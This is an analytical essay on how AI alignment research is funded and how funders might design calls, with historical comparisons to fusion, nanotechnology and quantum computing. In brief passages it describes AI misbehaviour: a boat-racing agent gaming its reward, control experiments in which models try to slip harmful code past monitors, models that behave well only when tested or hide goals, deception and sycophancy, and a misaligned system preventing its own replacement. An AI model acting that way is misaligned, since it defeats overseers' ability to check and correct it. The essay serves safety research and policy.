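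The first two steps are strong as claims about what is possible, but the other two depend more on how people build the system. A chess program, for example, pursues its goal extremely well but does nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it evaluates only positions on the board.

Early evidence for the fourth step came from toy examples. In 2016 OpenAI researchers trained a program on a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points. It learned to circle a lagoon hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players by about 20 percent without finishing the race. This showed that a system can do well by its makers' measure and still fail at what they wanted, but not how often this would happen in more capable systems or whether research could prevent it.

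### Philanthropy and the first public call

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in California, had no such system to experiment on, so it worked on mathematics. Its best-known result, published in 2016, concerns how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to statements it has not yet proved. MIRI's researchers treated the probabilities as market prices and found a way to set them so that no efficient trading strategy could make unlimited profits at limited risk. A reasoner using this method would learn, for example, to give about a 10 percent chance to the claim that some distant digit of pi is 7, long before it could calculate the digit.

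Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. In 2017, after an outside expert praised a new MIRI result, Open Philanthropy gave it $3.75 million over three years. MIRI reported in 2020 that the line of research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, and by 2024 it had turned mainly to warning policymakers and the public. Its mathematics has not led to a method for aligning any real system.

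Other donors spread their money more widely. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, funded mostly by Elon Musk, gave about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start a center at Berkeley in 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The OpenAI grant is hard to classify because OpenAI was building AI as well as studying its safety.

One of the first public calls came in February 2023, when NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for machine learning safety research. According to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the call followed a year of negotiation, so planning had begun before ChatGPT was released. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total.

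One of the failures the National Science Foundation (NSF) wanted to prevent was "competently achieving unintended objectives", the danger described in the possibility argument. But applicants had to define safety precisely and list the conditions under which it would hold. Projects costing more than $800,000 also had to include experiments on an actual system, or NSF would return the proposals without review. Purely theoretical work on future systems therefore could not get a large grant.

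The foundation also ruled out proposals that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better accuracy. Without that rule, researchers could have relabeled almost any advance in machine learning as safety work. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

### Britain's two programs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Britain's counterpart to DARPA, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million. The original plan relied on a "gatekeeper", software that would check an AI system's proposals. If the AI proposed a way to balance a power grid, for example, the gatekeeper would check the proposal against a mathematical model of the grid and allow it only with a proof that it met a written safety requirement. ARIA divided the work into tools for writing such models and proofs, machine learning to produce AI that could use them, and applications.

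In November 2025 ARIA stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. David Dalrymple, the program's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He had thought it more likely than not that he would reject every applicant anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

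As a second reason for changing course, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* says that timely international agreement on using a gatekeeper had become less likely. The program now concentrates on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that it works.

It made sense to stop paying for abilities that companies were about to supply. The move to cybersecurity is a larger change. A proven firewall could protect a power grid from hackers, including AI systems, but it would not show that a powerful AI system had the goals its makers intended. This is goal drift, though ARIA announced the change and gave its reasons.

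Britain's other program, the Alignment Project, is closer to the original concern. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched it in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, charities and companies. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first grants and raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project had received more than 800 applications from 42 countries.

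The winners include economists from Yale and MIT who are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, such as when a system should forget what it has learned about a user. Two Stanford researchers are testing a training method designed to follow a known probability distribution, which could make the resulting model easier to predict. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is designing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The checker's training is meant to minimize its tendency to act on its own.

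In February, UK AISI promised to open another funding round that summer. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* stated that a similar program was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The institute also has a smaller Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on AI safety and security, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

### Public and private money in late 2026

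The latest American program is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF are running with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) sets out research on three topics from the administration's 2025 AI plan: interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it tries), and robustness against attack. According to NSF's *AI Forge*, a forum of companies, universities and agencies will choose and fund university-led projects. The program's purpose is national security, and NSF's description uses the word "aligning" only about government, academia and industry.

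Canada is funding four projects within the Alignment Project, each with up to C$165,000 a year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). In 2025, the European Commission sought bids for about €9 million of technical work on the risks of advanced AI, including loss of control. That work is meant to help the Commission enforce the EU's AI Act, so it mainly involves evaluating models rather than finding new ways to align them.

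| Program | Sponsor | Amount | Dates | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | NSF, with philanthropic partners | $20 million planned | Fiscal 2023 and 2024; closed | Safety guarantees, monitoring, interpretability |
| Safeguarded AI | ARIA | £59 million | Since 2024; changed course in 2025 | Tools for proving that systems are safe; cybersecurity |
| Alignment Project | UK AISI and partners | £27 million | Since 2025; closed to applications | Alignment and control, across many fields |
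| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | C$1 million | Announced February 2026 | Four alignment projects |
| AI safety tender | European Commission | About €9 million | 2025 | Evaluating risks, including loss of control |
| AI Forge | NSF and DARPA | Not stated | Forum due in summer 2026 | Interpretability, control, robustness |

The stated amounts total very roughly $145 million over several years, some of it from companies and philanthropists. This excludes governments' in-house research, such as the work of the AI Security Institute's technical staff.

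Philanthropy now provides much more money than the public programs in the table. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, more than twice the total for those public programs.

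Those figures cover technical safety, security and building up the field, so they overstate spending on alignment. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects among Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, or 7 percent of that year's broader total.

Company spending is harder to compare, because AI developers do not usually report alignment research separately. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* reports a $7.5 million grant from the company to the Alignment Project, but the grant is a poor guide to what OpenAI spends on its own researchers and computing. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

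Future US totals may be even harder to interpret. NSF spends more than $700 million a year on AI, and a September 2026 executive order requires it to call the field "super intelligence". NSF's *Super Intelligence* accordingly describes the foundation as having funded super intelligence research since the early 1960s. Only the name has changed, so someone could easily mistake the $700 million for spending on systems far more capable than people.

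### Three kinds of target

Sponsors rarely classify their grants by the kind of AI system studied, so sorting them takes some judgment. Many projects fit more than one row.

| Target | Examples of funded work | What researchers can test |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Resistance to misuse and attack; experiments required by NSF's 2023 call | The models themselves |
| Foreseeable successors | AI control; ways to supervise systems that outperform their supervisors | Today's models as stand-ins |
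| Systems unlike either | MIRI's mathematics; guarantees meant to hold for superintelligence | Proofs, and whether real systems satisfy their assumptions |

Control research uses current models as stand-ins for future ones. Researchers might tell a current model to slip harmful code past a monitor, then improve the monitor until it catches the attempts. The result is useful for the next generation of models only if they are not much better at hiding harmful code than the model tested. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped develop this approach.

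Researchers need results that do not depend on one design if those results are to apply to systems unlike today's. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), founded by cryptographers and other researchers, wants to define safety precisely and prove which guarantees are possible. It also plans to study whether the guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. A valid proof applies to any system that satisfies its assumptions, however capable, but someone still has to show that a real system satisfies them. Dyakonov raised the same difficulty about the threshold theorem in quantum computing.

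The largest grant described here for work on superintelligence is private. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an initial $108 million, with another $52 million conditional on hiring and computing needs. Resolution is a nonprofit whose chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from the AI Security Institute. It plans to develop theory alongside experiments on small and medium-sized models, and it would consider learning why alignment is hard a worthwhile result.

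People in the field disagree about whether this can work. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate in which MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be beyond current human institutions. Irving signaled strong disagreement. If Yudkowsky is right, the main benefit of Resolution's research would be evidence of the danger, which would help only if developers or governments acted on it.

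### When is an hour of research worth most?

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, that work close to a threat is worth more, other things being equal, because people understand the threat better and can fit their efforts to it. But he saw three reasons to do some work early. It can change a field's direction before people have invested heavily in the wrong one, make researchers better at what they do, and bring in more people to work later.

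A made-up example shows how these effects compete. Suppose technical research loses 10 percent of its value for each year it comes before the system it concerns, because more of its assumptions turn out wrong, while the benefit of each year spent recruiting and training grows by 20 percent a year. The table compares both with the value of one year of research done just before the system arrives.

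| Years before the system | Technical research | Recruiting and training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 | 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.2² = 1.44 |

Recruiting is worth about 18 times as much as technical work when done ten years ahead of the systems, but less than twice as much when done two years ahead. The calculation assumes that recruits work on the right problems, but some people who enter the field through alignment may end up making AI more capable instead. It also leaves out work that has to happen in sequence, which extra people cannot speed up much at the end.

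Alignment's history fits Ord's argument fairly well. MIRI's early mathematics has had little direct use, but the field has grown from the 37 projects of 2015 to the 800 applications Britain received a decade later. Early donors cannot take credit for all of that growth, because ChatGPT would have drawn researchers to the subject anyway.

The balance is harder to judge because it is difficult to predict when powerful AI will arrive. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for the possibility that it arrives within a few years, yet it also spends heavily on new organizations and finds more promising projects than people to carry them out. *Industrializing a small field* argues that funders mostly wait for applications and should instead approach senior academics in neighboring fields. Coefficient Giving did something close to this when it approved $10 million to help the Fields Medal-winning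 mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. It made the decision 12 days after their first conversation.

### When agents do the research

Alignment researchers can now observe some of what they once had to guess about AI systems. They can watch AI agents plan, write code and sometimes deceive people, and they can also have the agents work on alignment problems.

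In an earlier 2026 study, Anthropic had nine agents look for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. The weaker model stands in for people supervising an AI system more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered,

(result − result with weak labels) / (result with correct labels − result with weak labels).

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that its agents reached a score of 0.97 on one set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. If plain training on weak labels gave 60 percent accuracy and training on correct labels gave 80 percent, a score of 0.97 would mean 79.4 percent accuracy.

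In August, a broader study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures to reduce in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents proposed training methods and data, tested them on several safety benchmarks and tried again, while keeping the models' general abilities largely intact.

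The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not optimized for, on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while experienced human researchers closed 20 percent. If the original model scored 40 percent, the agents would raise its score to 91 percent and the human researchers would raise it to 52 percent.

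*Automated alignment researchers* (2026) compares the average of the agents' best ideas with the average human idea, and the agents could test their ideas repeatedly. Some of the difference between the agents and people therefore comes from the agents having many attempts. Being able to make many attempts easily is still a real advantage, and the results on unfamiliar tests make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned to beat particular benchmarks.

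Agents are also speeding up theory. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes how agents at Resolution translated a difficult mathematical theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A researcher and the agents first wrote a 112-page plan, and the agents then produced about 600,000 lines in roughly a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000. Resolution hopes to use the theorem to study why trained models behave as they do on new data. The proof followed existing literature, so the work adds a tool for alignment research but does not yet provide a new method of alignment.

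### Failures without a benchmark

Chen and his colleagues chose their ten failures because public benchmarks could already measure them. An alternative title for the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, therefore describes the result better. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could score perfectly on every benchmark, and agents trying to raise that score would have no sign that anything was wrong. The larger models in the study were also much closer to today's systems than to a superintelligence.

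*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that research by AI agents could persuade people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them. A shared mistake would be enough. If ten independent checks each have a 10 percent chance of missing a flaw, all ten will miss it about once in ten billion cases. But if the same kind of model designed all ten checks and they tend to miss the same flaws, the chance that all ten miss it could be close to 10 percent.

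People could check the agents' work for such mistakes, but that takes time and skill. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* uses three research runs to argue that people need better tools for telling whether the results are useful. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* recommends first using agents for experiments that help people evaluate AI work, such as research on detecting hidden plans. Researchers would then start with work whose answers they can still check, though they would eventually have to judge work on failures for which no test exists.

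## Which lessons can funders of alignment research draw, and how well do they hold?

The histories of fusion, nanotechnology and quantum computing suggest at least six lessons for funders of research on AI systems that do not exist yet. Each lesson has some supporting evidence and at least one counterexample, so funders would do better to treat them as questions to ask about a draft program than as rules.

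### Fund work on the strongest objection in principle

Noise was the strongest objection to quantum computers in the mid-1990s, and within about five years theorists had answered it on paper with error-correcting codes and the threshold theorem.

Fusion researchers could not have done the same. Their worst surprise was that a tokamak holds its heat less well the more it is heated, which they learned from experiments on tokamaks. A grant for theoretical work in 1976 would probably not have established this.

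In alignment, the strongest objection is probably that a system more capable than its supervisors could pass every test they devise and still have goals they would reject. Theorists could try to prove when testing can reveal a hidden goal and when it cannot. Experimenters could train small models to hide a goal and see which researchers can find it. A proof that some kind of test can never work would also be worth funding.

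Critics should choose the objection that applicants have to address, because applicants will tend to pick one they can answer. Even critics can choose badly. Smalley's "fat fingers" argument got most of the attention in the nanotechnology debate, but the harder question was how anyone would make the first rigid tool.

### Define the goal so that relabeling shows

US agencies defined nanotechnology largely by size, and some officials estimated that existing research made up 25 to 30 percent of the funding increase for fiscal 2002.

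But relabeled work can be good. The physicists in Boulder who built the first quantum logic gate used equipment from their atomic clock research, and a strict rule against old work under a new name might have excluded them. It makes more sense for funders to expose relabeling than to forbid it.

An alignment funder could ask every laboratory that applies what it would do without the grant, and which result would matter for a much more capable system even if it made no difference to today's products. If the funder publishes the answers, an auditor can later compare them with what the laboratory did.

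An AI model could help screen applications for old work by finding an applicant's earlier papers, but a person should decide whether the new project differs from them. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* (2026) reports that when LLMs judge novelty, small changes to the setup can produce very different verdicts.

### Set milestones that survive a change of method

Fusion researchers could compare any two machines by temperature, density and confinement time, so the Soviet tokamak could overtake the American designs even though the US government was not funding tokamaks.

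If any machine can compete on a measure, someone can raise the number without getting closer to a reactor. In 1978, for example, Alcator A set a record triple product with a plasma far too cold to ignite.

"Publish three papers on interpretability" is a poor milestone for alignment because it ties the grant to one method and doesn't test whether that method works. A better milestone would have an outside team hide a flaw in a model and require the grantee to find it by any method. The funder would also need to set a minimum difficulty for the test, equivalent to the minimum temperature for ignition in fusion. For example, the model under test might have to be more capable than the people or models checking it, by a margin that grows each year.

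### Promise no date that the budget does not back

In a 1980 act, Congress set a date of about 2000 for a fusion plant, but by fiscal 1988 it was appropriating 43 percent of the funding the act implied.

The 2026 order on post-quantum cryptography also set deadlines without providing money, but it may work because agencies can buy products that already meet the new standards and the government can refuse to buy others. An unfunded deadline can speed up work that people already know how to do. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, so on this point alignment looks more like fusion.

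A funder can make promises about things it controls, such as how long funding will last and when reviewers will decide whether to extend a grant. Even these promises can be hard to keep, as happened with the Alignment Project's promised second round.

### Specify the danger so that outsiders can attack the defenses

Outsiders broke SIKE and HAWK before either became a standard, because the designs were public and everyone agreed on what counted as a break.

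Toxicologists worked out which carbon nanotubes were likely to be dangerous from their resemblance to asbestos, with no attacker to consider and no formal definition of harm.

The advice is harder to follow in alignment than in cryptography, because theorists could list what a quantum computer could do, but nobody can do that for a superintelligence. A funder can still specify what an attacker has access to, for instance that the attacker controls part of the training data but can't see the monitor's code. If people with that access can defeat a defense, a more capable AI system very likely could too. Their failure would be much weaker evidence that the defense works, because the future system might find an attack they missed.

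Attacks also have to be easy to check, as the one on HAWK was because it produced the key. A claim to have found a hidden goal is similarly easy to check if someone planted the goal deliberately, since that person knows the answer, but not if the goal arose by accident.

### Bring in neighboring fields early

The 1994 workshop on quantum computing brought physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists together with people from the intelligence agencies, and NIST had a working logic gate 16 months later.

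Nanotechnology's organizers also consulted widely. Newcomers to a field bring their habits as well as their skills, and the more than 150 experts who helped set the program's directions steered it toward work their own fields already did.

*Industrializing a small field* gives an example of what funders may be missing. Research on verifying AI agreements has adopted a cryptographic framework that Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell published in 2010 for dealing with parties who will cheat only if they are unlikely to get caught. The essay reports no public sign that any AI safety funder had asked either of them to do more. The Alignment Project does fund cryptographers, but mostly for work on watermarks, backdoors and proofs that certain problems are hard, and only one grant is explicitly about verification. This may reflect a sensible choice by the project or just the kind of work the cryptographers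 already liked doing.

The essay's model for recruitment is the Manhattan Project. British scientists had calculated that a bomb needed only a few kilograms of uranium, but the head of the American uranium committee locked their report in his safe. The work sped up after Vannevar Bush got authority and money from Roosevelt and personally recruited senior scientists, who mobilized others. However, Bush was recruiting for a project with a clear test of success.

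### Maynard and Dudley on public engagement

Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley wanted to involve many more people than scientists in neighboring fields. In a 2023 article for The Conversation, they argued that nanotechnology had avoided a public backlash because its leaders worked with activists, educators, policymakers and others who were not authorities on the subject. A backlash was a real danger, since environmental groups disputed claims that the technology was safe and extremists carried out a bombing campaign against researchers. Maynard and Dudley thought AI policy, by comparison, relied too heavily on company executives and technical experts. They wrote that people who don't understand a technology's details can often still understand its implications.

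That last point is good and applies especially to alignment, where someone has to decide whose intentions a system should follow. The historical claim is weaker. Nanotechnology mostly reached people inside chips, coatings and medicines that companies would have sold anyway, and there is little sign that the university centers for social research changed what agencies funded. Maynard also co-chaired the federal working group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects, so he helped lead the effort he praises.

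Engagement with many groups can still miss the most awkward one. Nobody from the Foresight Institute, for example, took part in the initiative's main workshop on social effects.

### Would a flood of public money ruin the field?

At least one alignment researcher has argued publicly that he would rather the field had no funding than government funding. His argument, made in a discussion of a hypothetical $100 billion a year, runs roughly as follows:

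1. Politicians do not understand the problem, so they spread the money for political reasons or defer to whoever looks like an expert.
2. The money attracts people whose projects concern alignment in name only, and they soon make up more than 90 percent of the field.
3. That majority decides which papers get attention, trains the newcomers and supplies the experts whom the government consults next time.

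Good research might still get done, but outsiders and newcomers could no longer find it. Cancer research has wasted money too, he argued, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, and alignment has no equivalent test.

His critics pointed out that machine learning is a huge field that gets a lot of public funding and makes progress. They also doubted that private funders judge technical details much better than governments do. One cited France, which pays for many permanent research posts and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals, the top prize for younger mathematicians, to America's 15. But mathematicians can check a proof and machine learning researchers can run a program, while an alignment theorem can be valid and still have nothing to do with any real system.

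Muehlhauser's study of young fields offers some support for spending. He found that ordinary methods such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centers had often worked. But he looked mainly at how fields grow, while the critic of public money expects alignment to grow and worries about what kind of field it will become.

A flood of applications for work relabeled as alignment could do harm even if reviewers stay as accurate as before. Suppose 1,000 people apply for grants and 100 of the proposals are truly about alignment. Reviewers pass 80 percent of those and wrongly pass 20 percent of the others. That lets through 80 alignment proposals and 180 others, so 31 percent of those that pass are truly about alignment. If news of the money then brings in 4,000 more applications, all of them relabeled, reviewers pass the same 80 alignment proposals and 980 others, and the share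 falls to under 8 percent.

Nanotechnology gives this worry some historical support. Quantum computing counts against the idea that government money is the cause, because US agencies paid for most of the early American work and still held research teams to demanding milestones. A funder's ability to tell good work from bad matters more than whether it is public or private. The public programs for alignment and related safety research described earlier total roughly $145 million over several years. The warning is about $100 billion a year, about 700 times as much, so it is a weak argument against doubling the funding for those programs.

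### Can anyone judge the proposals?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for safety research, and its results also show a good deal about whether people can. A model wrote 135 proposals, based on questions drawn mostly from real proposals. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal had four reviewers, who read it alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

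Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53 percent of the time, about what chance would give. After discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent, but only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence. For the final test, Baig and colleagues also required the scores to differ by at least two points, which left 92 pairs and an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

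The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the 92 pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. Changing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, since Fable 5 reached 69 percent on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models mean little.

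The comparison between models and people is not quite fair. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments and the models had not. A co-author conceded that it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal.

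For a funder, the 53 percent is more troubling than the 60. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each reviewer independently picks it with probability p. Two reviewers then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 53 percent implies that p, the chance that a reviewer picks the better of two proposals, is about 0.62. A majority vote of nine such reviewers would pick the better proposal about 78 percent of the time, so a large panel could make up for weak individual judgment. But the data are also consistent with a true agreement rate of 50 percent, in which case p is 0.5 and a panel of any size does no better than chance. Voting also doesn't help when reviewers share a mistake. In the 1960s, a panel choosing among America's five approaches to fusion could have agreed unanimously and still missed the tokamak, which was not one of the five.

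Researchers can resolve some of their disagreements by talking. In 17 percent of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9 percent one did not know of relevant earlier work. Another 23 percent came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, and 21 percent from different ways of weighing importance, novelty and practicality. Baig and colleagues recommend giving reviewers proposals from their own narrow specialties. That should help with the differing expectations, though specialists may also overrate work in their own specialty.

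AI does much better at research when someone else has chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research and measured how much computing their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human attempts, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

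*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models read the literature up to 2025 and propose research, then compared the proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This comparison measures how well a model predicts a field, which is not quite what a funder of unbuilt systems needs, because a 1993 proposal to factor numbers with a quantum computer would have scored badly.

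A funder can therefore get cheap help with designing experiments, but it still has to choose the questions. The experts it consults may barely agree, which is a reason to spread money over several approaches, and perhaps to choose by lottery among proposals that reviewers can't rank.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

People study fusion, nanotechnology and quantum computing because they are famous. Most possibility arguments never led to a national program, and nobody wrote their histories. With only three cases, it is also easy to find meaningless patterns. Suppose someone lists 20 yes-or-no features of research programs, each as random as a coin toss. On average, one in eight will be present in quantum computing and absent from the other two, so chance alone would produce two or three apparent explanations for quantum computing's success.

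AI also advances faster than fusion did. In the twentieth century, a fusion funder could wait ten years for a better machine, and no company was going to build a power plant in the meantime. AI companies are building more capable systems whether or not anyone funds alignment. A three-year grant may begin with one generation of models and end several generations later. Britain's ARIA dropped part of its Safeguarded AI program because commercial models were overtaking it. One benefit of this speed is that alignment researchers can experiment on real systems that are at least predecessors of the ones they worry about, which Drexler could not do for nanotechnology.

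Success is also harder to recognize in alignment research than in fusion, where a machine either passes Q = 1 or doesn't. In Anthropic's August study of automated alignment research, an agent could try many ideas in a day because each test meant training a small model for about 30 minutes on a single processor and scoring it on a benchmark. No benchmark can show in the same way that a model has no hidden goal. Cryptographers have a milder version of this problem, since nobody has proved that lattice-based ciphers are secure. But they can replace a cipher that fails, whereas a sufficiently capable misaligned system might prevent anyone from replacing it.

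Finally, alignment research can speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. A training method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, whereas studying the toxicity of nanotubes did not help anyone build an assembler. The critic of public money thought this alone would make a big government program harmful. The same argument came up over *TASTE*, when a reader complained that Anthropic could use such a benchmark to train models with better research judgment of every kind. The author accepted that there was some risk, but expected safety researchers to gain more from the method than others would. Neither side had data. Funders need to judge how far a grant advances safety compared with capability. A project that brings a needed safeguard forward by six months and the dangerous system forward by one month still gains five months, but no reviewer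 can estimate either figure with much confidence.

### A $20 million call, drafted twice

A government agency might have $20 million to spend over three years on aligning AI systems that nobody has built. Its first draft of a call for proposals might offer 20 grants of $1 million for "research that advances the safety of future AI". Applicants would explain how their work was relevant. The agency would count papers, citations and students trained, and would promise in its announcement to deliver reliable methods for aligning superintelligence by 2030.

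Almost any machine learning laboratory could apply with the project it already had in mind. The draft contains nothing the agency could use in 2029 to judge whether its funding had achieved anything.

The agency could revise it one lesson at a time.

The agency would start by asking known critics of alignment research for the strongest objection. Suppose they answer that a system might behave well only while people are testing it. The agency would then set aside $4 million for four teams to study that problem, and say that a convincing negative result counts as success. If the critics chose the wrong objection, a fifth of the budget would go to a side issue.

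To expose relabeling, the funder requires each applicant to list current grants and describe what the laboratory would do without the money. Four reviewers each spend an hour on every application, then discuss the ones they disagree about. For 1,000 applications, those hours add up to 4,000 and cost $500,000 at $125 an hour. Some good scientists will not apply because of the extra forms, and a reviewer may reject a group whose existing work would have proved useful, as atomic-clock research did for quantum computing.

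The agency replaces the count of papers with a yearly test in which outsiders hide flaws in models and grantees look for them. Building and running the test costs $2 million. Theorists cannot enter it, so their milestone is to state the assumptions behind their proofs and show whether some real system satisfies them.

Removing the 2030 promise costs no money, but the program may lose its main supporter in the legislature, who wanted something to announce. In exchange, the agency secures all three years' funding before it signs any grant. This protects the teams from a bad budget year but makes it harder to move the money if AI changes direction.

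Another $3 million pays outsiders to break the defenses that grantees propose. The agency must first write down what an attacker may see and change, and some worrying attackers will not fit that description. It also needs a rule for withholding attacks that would work on products already in use.

The last $1.5 million goes to 15 planning grants of $100,000 each for people in cryptography, economics, control engineering and similar fields, whom the staff approach directly. Several of them will look into the problem and then return to their own fields.

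| Use of the $20 million | First draft ($ million) | Revised ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Open research grants | 20.0 | 9.0 |
| Grants on the strongest objection | 0 | 4.0 |
| Extra review | 0 | 0.5 |
| Yearly test with hidden flaws | 0 | 2.0 |
| Outside attackers | 0 | 3.0 |
| Planning grants for newcomers | 0 | 1.5 |

The revised call funds 13 full research grants instead of 20, which is a large sacrifice for better information. Under the earlier assumptions, 31 percent of the proposals that pass review are truly about alignment, so the first draft would fund about six good projects. For 13 grants to include as many, that share must rise to about 47 percent, which requires reviewers to wrongly pass only 10 percent of bad proposals instead of 20. If the extra questions and discussions reduce that error rate only to 15 percent, the revised call would fund about five good projects. The agency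 would then have given up one good project for $5 million worth of tests and attacks, which might show which of the other five had produced something that works.
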